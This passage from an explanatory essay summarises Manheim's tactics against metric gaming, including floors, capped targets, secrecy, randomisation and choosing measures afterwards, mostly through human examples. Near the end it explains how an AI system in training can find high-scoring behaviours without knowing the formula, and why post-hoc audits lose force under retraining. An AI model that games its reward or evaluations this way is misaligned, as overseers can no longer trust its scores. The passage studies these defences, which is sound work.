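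Whenever the feature competes with the proxy for resources, the system will push the feature down to exactly the floor, so the floor should be a level people could live with permanently. In an example from Manheim, regulators limited the hours flight crews could work, and airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left some crews more overworked than before.

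A floor protects a feature that the proxy omits only if someone can measure that feature honestly. For example, a floor on the number of satisfied residents is useless if the city can meet it by discouraging complaints.

The counterpart of a floor is a target beyond which there is no further reward. Manheim suggests this for sales staff, who have less reason to pester customers once they have earned their bonus. Such a target reduces all optimisation pressure, including pressure that would have done good. Some climate schemes, for example, set targets that were too easy, so countries that met them had no reason to cut emissions further.

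### Secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric afterwards

The remaining tactics are for people who change their behaviour because they know how somebody will judge them. Manheim discusses three.

Exams work because pupils know the subject but not the questions, so learning the subject is the best way to prepare. Keeping a metric secret fails if people don't understand the goal, since they then have nothing to aim for. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people work out the metric from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the scores have a reason to leak it. Exam boards avoid this by writing new questions every year.

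Randomisation reduces the incentive to fake a score. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben wanted loans from a lender that scored the number of calls they made. Ben's honest score was higher, 12 against 10, but once they knew the rule, Ann had more time for pointless calls and overtook him, 14 to 13. If the lender announces that it will toss a coin to decide whether calls count, each pointless call is worth half as much on average, so both borrowers make half as many of them. Ben then wins 12.5 to 12 if calls count.

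When decisions are random, two identical borrowers can get different answers, which many people would consider unfair. Random rewards also weaken the incentive for useful effort. If a school tosses a coin to decide whether an essay counts, pupils will spend less time on padding, but also less on thinking.

Choosing the metric after the fact lets an evaluator see how people behaved and ignore any measure they distorted. It also allows favouritism, since the evaluator can pick whichever measure supports a decision already made. Manheim suggests publishing a fixed list of measures in advance and allowing the evaluator only to drop or reweight them, or giving the choice to an outsider. Choosing the metric late also makes people wait longer for feedback.

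These tactics work less well on a system in training than on people. Secrecy offers little protection because the system can try many behaviours and keep those that score well, without access to the formula. Random weights don't help much either. If the objective is a weighted sum and the weights change randomly from one trial to the next, a system that maximises its average score behaves exactly as if each weight were fixed at its average.

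Choosing measures afterwards transfers better to AI systems. An auditor can pick new checks after training, so the system won't have been optimised for them. That advantage shrinks if developers retrain the system until it passes.

If the list of measures omits something, none of the three tactics adds it. A secret, randomised, carefully chosen set of crime statistics, for example, would still leave out assaults that victims never report.

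Manheim argues that the best choice is sometimes not to measure at all. A milder option is to keep measuring but stop rewarding the result. Instead of paying bonuses for high scores, a company could use the scores to find its best people and ask them to help those who are struggling. This removes most of the pressure on the metric, along with any good that pressure did. It can be hard to sustain, because people are tempted to judge others by any scores they have. For example, schools in England introduced a reading check for six-year-olds to find those who needed help, and it soon became a way of grading their teachers.
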